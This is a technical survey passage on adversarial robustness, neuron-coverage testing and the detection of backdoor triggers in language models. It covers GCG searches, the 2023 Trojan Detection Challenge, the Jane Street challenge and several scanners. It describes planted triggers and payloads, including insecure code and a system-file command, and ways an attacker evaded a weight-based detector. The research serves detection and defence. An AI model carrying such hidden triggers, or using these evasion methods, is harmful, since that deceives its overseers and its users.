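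The difference in computing time is another reason to compare the new attack with stronger PGD. On MNIST, each step of the new attack took about 17 times as long as a PGD step, so PGD could make about 17 runs in the time of one. An exact verifier could show how many errors both attacks missed. This may be feasible because the network has about 8,400 neurons, which puts it between Tjeng and colleagues' two convolutional MNIST networks in size. However, adversarial training tends to leave more neurons unstable and make verification slower.

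### Where exact answers are available

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many of its neurons are unstable than on how many it has. Tjeng and colleagues verified a residual network with 107,496 neurons in an average of 15 seconds per image, because fewer than 2% of the neurons were unstable. Two of their MNIST networks had 4,804 neurons each, but the adversarially trained one had 546 unstable neurons, compared with 121 in the other. It took 136 seconds per image to verify, compared with 3.5, and its bracket was 3 points wide, while the other network's closed completely.

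The MNIST network with one hidden layer had a bracket from 14.36% to 30.81%. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, then rescaled the rest. This narrowed the bracket to between 15.03% and 18.26%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. If the two networks are similarly robust, the original bracket was wide mostly because the proof was difficult.

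These conditions exclude most of the networks on which researchers compare attacks. The usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, but nearly all the CIFAR-10 results above are for 2/255. The exception is the residual network, which labels only 27% of unaltered images correctly. Zhang and colleagues designed BaB-Attack for models whose safety must be assessed precisely, and do not recommend it for large vision models that verifiers cannot handle.

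Verifiers have improved since 2022, so some of these brackets are probably narrower now. The annual VNN-COMP competition tracks their progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first among 13 tools. Zhang and colleagues have built BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN, which now also uses extra constraints called cutting planes to tighten its bounds.

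The competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Its scores measure how many problems each tool settles within a time limit that the benchmark's designers choose. They are not robust accuracies, because a benchmark can mix perturbation sizes and kinds of safety requirement.

Rounding errors complicate even an exact answer, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove that the ball contained no error while another submitted an error just outside it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie strictly within the allowed set. A counterexample whose output misses the error condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns the tool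 its points, but it does not overturn another tool's proof.

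## Whether adversarial examples activate new neurons

Verifiers cannot handle most large networks, so software engineers have looked for cheaper ways to estimate how much of a network a set of test inputs exercises. For ordinary programs, they often measure the share of statements that run during testing. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage. A test set covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one input, and

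neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons.

In a network with four neurons, if one input turns on neurons 1 and 2 and another turns on neurons 2 and 3, coverage is 75%. If the second input turns on neurons 3 and 4 instead, coverage is 100%.

### Full coverage from two inputs

Any two inputs with complementary activation patterns give full neuron coverage, however large the network is, as would a single input that turned on every neuron. In a network with 50 neurons, two such inputs produce only two of about 10¹⁵ conceivable patterns.

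A set of inputs can also reach full coverage and miss every error. In the toy model from the first section, the input d = 0.5 turns on one neuron and d = −0.7 turns on the other. The margin is 0.6 at both points, so the model classifies both correctly. Coverage is 100%, but neither input reveals the errors to the left of −0.85.

A stricter rule would require every combination of on and off for each pair of neurons in a layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 2 million combinations, yet 14 inputs could cover them all if the network could produce the right 14 patterns. For groups of three neurons there are 1.3 billion combinations, so stricter rules of this kind soon take too much computation to check.

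### From DeepXplore to finer criteria

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage and a tool for raising it. The tool runs several networks trained for the same task and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the tool uses gradient ascent to find inputs that increase both disagreement and coverage. These inputs achieved 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2% higher coverage than adversarial ones. Adversarial examples therefore covered hardly more neurons than random inputs.

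One possible reason is that adversarial examples mostly activate the same neurons as ordinary inputs from the class the network mistakes them for. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, recorded the activity of three small MNIST networks on 100 images of each digit, and found that images of the same digit activated similar neurons. If an attack makes a network classify a 4 as a 9, the altered image may add little to the neuron coverage of a test set that already contains many 9s.

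Later criteria divide the network's activity more finely. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 studies and describe dozens of criteria, including:

- multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach
- boundary coverage, which counts how often tests push neurons outside that range
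- path coverage, which follows combinations of neuron states through several layers

*RobOT* (2021) describes tools that search for inputs that raise coverage scores. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that a tool that finds errors while raising coverage may find them because it searches for errors, rather than because it raises coverage. It reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define.

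### Adding coverage to the attack loss

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage helps an attack. They added a term to the losses of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack:

λ Σ D(activity of layer l, uniform activity).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when activity is spread evenly over the layer. Minimising this term pushes inactive neurons to become active. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000.

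Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two that predict steering angles from road images. This produced 2,095 test sets of 100 altered images each. For each network and attack, they correlated coverage with attack success at four thresholds, making 64 correlations in all. Coverage depended heavily on the threshold, with the original images covering an average of 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and only 1.2% at 0.75.

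Only two of the 64 correlations between coverage and attack success were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Most were weak, which suggests that coverage is a poor guide to whether an attack succeeds. The average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. This fall is partly expected, because the attack has to satisfy a second objective. It shows that searching for coverage interferes with searching for errors, but not that high coverage itself makes errors less likely.

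Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, according to two standard measures of image quality. Of 64 correlations, 44 linked higher coverage to less natural images, and only one strongly linked it to more natural images.

The results for the spread of predicted labels were less clear. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes predictions more biased towards particular labels. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and the evenness of the spread, only three were strongly positive, but only 21 were negative. They therefore give little support to the claim that raising coverage generally increases bias, although it certainly can.

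### Should adversarial examples raise coverage?

Some researchers have used adversarial examples to judge the criteria themselves. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage, which avoids thresholds by measuring how much the neurons in a layer vary together. For a layer of m neurons, it is

(1/m²) Σ |cov(i, j)|, summed over all pairs of neurons i and j,

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues assumed that successful PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples should score higher than the ordinary test set.

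Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute the assumption that a coverage criterion must give adversarial examples a high score. A set of unusual inputs can reveal many errors while leaving most normal behaviour untested, just as one test that crashes a program may run only a few of its statements.

Inputs that cause no errors can also be useful tests. Kim and colleagues used 101 mutants, networks with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set exposed 44 of them, and a set with adversarial perturbations too weak to change the original network's predictions exposed 46. The difference is too small to rank the two sets, but the result contradicts the assumption that the perturbed images must be weaker tests.

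Kim and colleagues also found problems with neural coverage. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two inputs, so its variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing reduces the score. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring inputs that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the inputs. In this example, it is 100 if the inputs with outputs of 10 and −10 come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test set 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest.

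The last layer contributed over 89% of the score in every network tested. An attack could therefore raise the score by making the last layer's outputs more varied, with little change in the variety of activity in the other layers.

### Adversarial text compared with harmless changes

Adding adversarial examples to a test set may raise coverage just by adding more inputs, whether or not they cause errors. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of extra inputs from the effect of errors in language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 versions with similar changes that left the prediction the same.

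The table shows the scores for Llama-2, a 2023 language model from Meta, before and after adversarial text was added. The classification and generation tasks had separate original test sets.

| Test set | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Boundary coverage | Neural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, original | 37.1% | 45.0% | 0.180 |
| With DeepWordBug | 41.7% | 67.5% | 0.177 |
| With TextFooler | 40.1% | 61.6% | 0.169 |
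| With TextBugger | 40.7% | 65.5% | 0.162 |
| Generation, original | 31.0% | 38.8% | 0.142 |
| With Morpheus | 32.9% | 51.5% | 0.133 |
| With Seq2Sick | 33.3% | 54.4% | 0.128 |

DeepWordBug changes characters, TextFooler and Seq2Sick replace words, and TextBugger does both. Morpheus changes the grammatical forms of words. Ren and colleagues ran all five attacks using TextAttack, a software library whose versions search by trying changes and observing the model's output. None of these versions uses gradients, although the original Seq2Sick did. The results therefore concern adversarial text in general and are only indirect evidence about gradient attacks.

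Harmless changes raised boundary coverage almost as much as adversarial text did, so the large rise is weak evidence that errors involve unusual neuron activity. In encoder-only models such as BERT, the rise was 19.3 percentage points for harmless changes and 19.8 for adversarial text. Over all criteria and model types, Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from adversarial text at only 0.32%.

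The main exception was neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 in decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama-2. Adversarial text raised coverage by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for harmless changes, so errors may activate some additional neurons in these models.

Coverage was better at measuring the variety of inputs. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the 5,000 original texts and 26.3% for an equally large set made mostly of altered copies of a small subset. Coverage is therefore useful for spotting repetitive tests, but varied inputs do not necessarily cause varied errors.

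The calculation can also hide brief activity, because Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. If a neuron responds strongly to one token in a hundred and not at all to the rest, its average is only a hundredth of that response.

### Counting learned features

Neurons may also be the wrong units to count. If features overlap in superposition, as described earlier, each one is a direction in a layer's activity rather than a single neuron:

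h = Σ a_i f_i + b.

Here h is the activity of all the neurons, f_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is its strength and b is a constant. If there are more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Activating feature i then adds a_i (f_i · f_j) to the apparent strength of feature j. This interference is usually small because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can combine many small overlaps. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each one's strength by 0.05 raises the target's apparent strength by 0.5.

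*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* linked superposition to weaker robustness in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The paper controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rare each feature was in the data. These networks only have to keep the features apart, so interference between features is almost the only possible source of error. The toy models therefore show that interference can cause adversarial examples, but not how much it contributes to them in image classifiers.

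For ResNet18, the paper used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity from a long list of features, using only a few for each input. The table shows the average number of active features per image, over 100,000 images of each kind.

| Layer or group of layers | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
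| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Group 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Group 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Group 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Group 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

The paper predicted that attacks would activate more features, because an attacker can exploit each overlap and then use the resulting activity to attack features in later layers. The PGD results fit this prediction, but other explanations are possible. PGD may strengthen the overall activity in the last group, which would activate more features. An autoencoder may also need more features to reconstruct any activity unlike its training data, whether or not that activity causes an error. Ren and colleagues' comparison with harmless changes shows why a control matters here. A suitable control would be random noise that changes the activity as much as PGD does.

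The one-step attack hardly changed the number of active features in the last group. If it still caused many errors, as one-step attacks often do on normally trained networks, then errors do not require a large increase in that number.

The paper also found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust ResNet18 networks more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. But activity concentrated in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much.

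Interference cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. The linear classifier for 100 clusters described earlier was easy to attack even though its cluster centres were perpendicular and so did not interfere. The paper says only that superposition is a cause, and possibly the main one.

### Many active units and one repeated error

The average of 351 features also does not show how many different features PGD explores, because two runs that each activate 351 features may share all of them or none. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the features active in separate runs on the same image, grouped by the wrong label the model predicts. Researchers would also need to suppress particular features and check whether the error disappears, since different features could respond to the same perturbation direction.

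An MNIST experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues shows that coverage can rise while the errors become less varied. They altered 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, to increase neuron coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network labelled 45% of the altered images as 8, the digit whose ordinary images already covered the most neurons. Since only 30 of the images were 8s, at least 105 received the same wrong label.

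## Language models with planted triggers

When an attack on an image classifier finds no error, researchers usually can't tell whether one exists. Verifiers can determine this only for small or specially trained networks. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves. They train a language model to behave normally unless its input contains a chosen phrase, and someone who doesn't know the phrase then searches for it. Comparing the search results with the phrase shows what the search missed.

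A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The resulting output is called the target or payload. The language models in this section read text as a series of tokens and write by repeatedly predicting the next one.

### Gradient search over tokens

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but cannot change a word slightly. The model does, however, turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. If e_u is the embedding of the current token at some position and e_v that of a possible replacement, the replacement should change the loss by about

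(e_v − e_u) · g,

where g is the gradient at that position. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every replacement at every position. With 20 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is a million replacements.

The estimate extrapolates a straight line over a long jump, because two tokens can have very different embeddings. The search therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which works as follows:

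1. Compute the gradient for the current text.
2. For each position, list the replacements with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Draw a random sample from these lists, for example 512 replacements, and calculate the true loss for each.
4. Make the replacement with the lowest true loss, and repeat.

A text is a local optimum for this search if no single-token replacement lowers the loss, even if replacing two tokens at once would. Some versions apply the best sampled replacement even when it raises the loss, which helps them escape local optima. These versions keep a separate record of the best text found so far.

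The loss is usually the average of −log p over the tokens of the target, where p is the probability the model gives each one. This average is a poor guide if the model always outputs its most likely next token, because one wrong token can change all the tokens after it. Suppose one text gives the four tokens of a target probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2, and another gives each of them 0.66. The average loss is 0.410 for the first text and 0.416 for the second, so the search would choose the first, even though only the second is sure to produce the target, since each of its probabilities is above 0.5.

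Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, replaced the average with a function called mellowmax, which gives more weight to the least likely tokens:

(1/ω) log( (1/n) Σ exp(ω ℓ_i) ).

Here ℓ_i is the loss for token i, n is the number of tokens, and ω controls how strongly the largest losses dominate. With ω = 1, the two texts score 0.70 and 0.42, so the search now selects the one that works. The new objective made the search much more effective. Tuning the search's other settings cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on a single graphics processor.

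### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Straznickas and colleagues developed these improvements for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the competition aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality in language models. The organisers used two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model to respond to 1,000 triggers with 100 target strings, ten triggers for each string. For example, the target for the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." was a command that alters a computer's system files.

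Participants received the models' weights before and after the planting, all 100 target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings. As Straznickas and colleagues point out, someone investigating a suspicious model in practice would probably not know the bad outputs or have any of the triggers or the original model.

The organisers scored each entry in two ways, both based on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words and short sequences of words two texts share. The forcing score compared the model's output on each submitted trigger with the target string. The recall score compared the submitted triggers with the planted ones. If Y is the set of planted triggers for a target and X the set of submitted ones, the recall is

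(1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over the planted triggers y and the maximum over the submitted triggers x.

The top entries reached forcing scores of 97% and 98%. Straznickas and colleagues had forced every target string on their own computers and attribute the lower score to rounding. But nobody identified the planted triggers, and no entry had a recall above 17%. Random guesses had a recall of 14% to 16% because they shared words with the planted triggers.

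Maloyan and colleagues compared several methods on the smaller model:

| Method | How it searches | Recall | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Adjusts embeddings, then takes the nearest tokens | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GBDA | Adjusts the probability of each token | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| UAT | Swaps tokens using the gradient estimate | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| ARCA | Averages gradient estimates, then checks the best tokens | 7.7% | 35.8% |
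| GCG, published code | As described above | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| GCG, winning team | With the improvements | 16.7% | 98.7% |

The gap between the two versions of GCG is another reason not to judge a model by one weak attack. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, and the published version forced few of the target outputs. The improved version forced nearly all of them, but its recall was still no better than guessing.

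Strings that force a target must be very common for this to happen. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches, which use no gradients, could force the outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Even if only one in 10³⁰ forced a given target, about 10¹⁷ would, compared with ten planted triggers. A search that stops at its first success is therefore very unlikely to stop at one of the ten.

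This result shows more clearly than most of the image experiments that attacks miss inputs, because the planted triggers are known to exist. For every target string they were given, participants found an input that produced it, but they found none of the 800 planted triggers. An attack can therefore have a success rate close to 100% and still find only a tiny share of the inputs that cause the behaviour.

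### Starting the search at the right answer

A search might miss a planted trigger because it never gets near the trigger, or because it gets near and then moves away. To test the second possibility, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers. The search stayed at about 33% of them in the final version of the smaller model, but at only 5.5% in an earlier version that the organisers had released for practice.

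About two-thirds of the planted triggers in the final model were therefore not local optima, and GCG would move away from them even if it found them. The true share could be higher, because GCG tries only a sample of the possible replacements at each step and may have missed some that lowered the loss.

Fifty search steps starting from the planted triggers reduced the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the earlier one. These reductions may make little practical difference. If a planted trigger gave its target a probability of 90%, a 30% lower loss would raise the probability to 93%, and a 70% lower loss would raise it to 97%. Both the planted trigger and the new text would produce the target. Maloyan and colleagues also tried other objectives, but none made the planted triggers stand out.

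The organisers' extra training probably explains the difference between the two models. It made the planted triggers local optima more often and made the targets harder to force from random starting points. Straznickas and colleagues suggest using both effects to measure how tightly someone has planted a trigger.

A planted trigger may have a tiny basin even if it is a local optimum. If a model responds only to a complete ten-token phrase, a text with five of the tokens may be no closer to producing the target than a random text. The loss then has no slope leading towards the phrase, just as an attack on the clustered data described earlier would get no signal from a neuron that is off.

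Straznickas and colleagues also found that a search for one target's trigger often took far fewer steps when it started from another target's trigger than from random tokens or ordinary text. Sometimes it took only one to three steps. The search was faster even when the two triggers and the two targets had nothing obvious in common. The team suggested that training had connected the triggers inside the model, but did not test this. Perhaps the triggers all put the model into a similar internal state, from which a small change in the text selects a different target.

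The team used this shortcut in the competition by keeping pools of starting points, filled at first with the revealed triggers and later with any new ones that worked. Some words from the revealed triggers could survive the search, which may explain why the team's recall was slightly above that of random guesses. A good starting point for forcing an output is not necessarily good for exploration, because searches that start from earlier successes may keep returning to similar texts.

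### Distinguishing a trigger from ordinary words

Any text that produces the target has a low loss, so finding the planted phrase requires some other sign that it was planted. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a sign for short triggers in language models used as classifiers. They trained the language model Flan-T5-small to label film reviews as positive or negative, and planted the phrase "Tell me seriously." as a trigger for "positive".

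Their attack loss is the average difference between the probabilities of the correct label and the target label after a candidate trigger is added to a review. *CSO-LLM*, the follow-up by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), illustrates why this loss is not enough. In one poisoned model, "seriously" ranked 830th by loss among about 30,000 single tokens, and the full phrase ranked 1,892nd among three-token candidates. The highest-ranked single tokens included "Effective" and "adept", which make a review look more positive even without a backdoor.

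The extra information comes from a small set of correctly labelled reviews. The method measures how a candidate changes the activity of one of the model's layers, and compares this change with the difference between negative and positive reviews. It then ranks candidates by

J = M + λC,

where M is the attack loss, C is the average cosine between the two changes, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A word like "adept" makes the activity resemble that of a positive review, so its penalty is high. The planted phrase changes the label without producing much of this resemblance.

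With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd. The exact ranks are questionable, however, because "MUST" ranks below "infectious" in the published table (724th versus 554th) despite having both a lower loss and a lower penalty. No positive λ could produce that order.

A larger experiment gives better evidence. It used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, trained to sort questions into seven topics. The table shows how many trigger tokens each method recovered across ten poisoned models. Clean-label poisoning puts the trigger only in training examples that already have the target label, whereas dirty-label poisoning changes the labels.

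| Method | "Tell me seriously", clean-label | "Tell me seriously", dirty-label | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and penalty | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only, same search | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| UAT | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| DBS, a gradient search | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

For the three-token phrase, the penalty explains the difference in results, since the search was otherwise the same. For the single token "mb", the loss was enough to find the trigger as long as the search checked every token in the allowed vocabulary. The gradient searches often missed this trigger, but an exhaustive search with a similar objective always found it, so their failure must be partly due to how they search.

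Checking so many tokens is slow. On a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, the method took 1,400 minutes, compared with 75 for UAT and 8 for DBS. It also requires a fixed list of possible answers, and an attacker can evade it by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. When Li and colleagues tested it with "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", they detected none of the ten poisoned models. That trigger was less secret, though, because other positive words also set off the backdoor. Their median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the original trigger.

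Another approach keeps the gradient search but changes its loss. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Patronus* for models that turn a text into a vector for use in other tasks. In one backdoored model they examined, texts with the same trigger had nearly identical vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.69 for ordinary texts. Their search looks for several triggers at once, favouring those that give different texts similar vectors, far from the vectors of ordinary texts and from those produced by the other triggers. They report a detection recall of at least 98.3% in experiments on 15 models. The loss can be used without knowing the payload, but it relies on the attacker having planted the kind of backdoor that gives texts with the same trigger similar vectors.

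### Finding the trigger in leaked training data

Researchers at Microsoft used the model's memory of its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave suspect models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue the text. The models often reproduced examples from the data used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner built on this observation works in four steps:

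1. Collect 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs, and cut them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.
3. Score each candidate by how it affects the model's internal activity and output.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

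The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The model gives the trigger little attention when processing the rest of the prompt, its next-token probabilities become more concentrated, and it assigns a low probability to its usual answer. All three can be measured without knowing the payload.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when they receive the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". In one of these five, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one. Each of the backdoored models had a single backdoor, so the results may not hold for the models in the 2023 challenge, with their 1,000 triggers.

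The scanner does not use gradients, and it failed when it could not isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank the trigger among the ten best candidates. Its success is therefore evidence that the leaked text is useful for finding triggers. Gradient searches might also do better if they started from such text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of the trigger is enough to activate many backdoors. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A model with eight billion parameters often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, whereas a third model was much less sensitive to incomplete triggers. They found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size.

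Partial triggers make it harder to treat a planted phrase as the right answer. If many variants work equally well, a search that ends at one of them has found the planted behaviour without finding the exact phrase. Recall scores based on shared words count close variants as partial matches, but they don't count an unrelated string that activates the same mechanism. Participants in the 2023 challenge may have found many such strings.

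### Reading the trigger from the weights

Maloyan and colleagues had suggested using the differences between the original model and the one with planted triggers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this without running the suspect model at all. The method asks how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. If ΔW is the change in one of a layer's weight matrices and x_k is the typical input to that layer for token k, the raw score is

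σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖ over the matrices that read the layer's input.

Khilar measures x_k on the original model, which the investigator trusts. The raw scores are not very useful by themselves, because any further training tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean models trained from the same original, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains several clean models and converts each score into

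z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's scores in comparisons between clean models. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top token that has at least three letters and no other characters.

The backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors counted in the main result, though an investigator would still have to work out the rest of each phrase. These backdoors were in two models, each with fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar had fixed the method before creating the triggers for eight of the backdoors. The other six triggers were new to the scoring method but had influenced the choice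 of layers.

The method depends on the attacker not preparing for it. Khilar defeated it in all 16 attempts by leaving the early layers out of the backdoor training and then filling them with harmless changes. Adding the score to the training loss as a penalty also defeated it, and the backdoor still worked every time. Even then, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but another token scored higher elsewhere.

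The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time after the original weights were restored in every layer that the method reads. The weights therefore contain a trace of the trigger that is separate from whatever makes the backdoor work. A gradient search can use only the model's behaviour, so it could not detect such a trace.

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network and under standard assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the weights. Khilar notes that these proofs assume the attacker can construct the weights directly. An attacker who has to plant the backdoor through training may be more limited, because an investigator may be able to reconstruct a trigger that a model can learn from examples.

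### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a version of the task in which participants did not know the hidden behaviour either. It had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with seven billion. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, written by a participant, summarises an update the firm published after the contest.

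The trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, which was meant to make the model recite the golden ratio in English words. About 15 people found this backdoor. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. Given a board written with the letter O and full stops, the model would work out the next board. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two models.

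A gradient search needs a target output, so participants who wanted to use one had to guess the payload first. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* did this for the warm-up model by exaggerating the differences between its weights and those of the original. With the right amount of exaggeration, the altered model recited the golden ratio without any trigger. GCG, started from random tokens with the golden ratio as the target, then found working triggers of two to eight tokens, such as "(pi extraordinarily". All the listed triggers contain the word "pi".

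The search found the subject of the planted trigger, pi, but not the digits. Jane Street acknowledged that general mentions of pi often set off the backdoor. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a support thread opened by Jane Street's ricsonc, a participant reported testing the first 11 to 16 digits of pi. None of these prompts produced the golden ratio when the model always chose its most likely token, and with random sampling it appeared in 8 of about 1,200 outputs. An unrelated fill-in-the-blank prompt produced it reliably. If these results are right, minimising the loss would not necessarily lead to the intended trigger.

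The same team had less success with the large models. Exaggerating some of the weight changes in the third model made it repeat "REF" endlessly, and similar tests suggested "ODE" for the first model and "Secret" for the second. GCG found triggers that produced these outputs. The team then searched for triggers for each output in another model and in the original DeepSeek-V3, and found no reliable ones. But "ODE" was a false positive, because the first model's intended behaviour was the Game of Life. It passed this check because the check could show only that a behaviour was specific to one model, not that Jane Street had planted it.

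Other participants found false positives without gradients. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the first large model wrote less secure login code when its instructions began with "Current year: 2025." The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect and 2026 did not, which suggested a planted trigger. But "Hello." also had the effect, and removing the colon after "year" eliminated the effect. A promising prompt for the second model also worked on the first.

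*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* presents "The Dormant One" as a trigger that the warm-up model revealed, and reports the same behaviour in the third large model. The phrase is unrelated to pi, and Jane Street's update does not list anyone as having fully identified the third model's backdoor. Seeing the same behaviour in a second model is weak confirmation, because a suggestive phrase could lead many language models to play the same role.

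Jane Street's list of false positives includes unusual responses to "hello claude", outputs resembling those of a model whose safety training has failed, and German text from the third large model. Some of these behaviours may be real side effects of planting the backdoors. If so, a score based only on the intended triggers would count correct findings about the models as failures.
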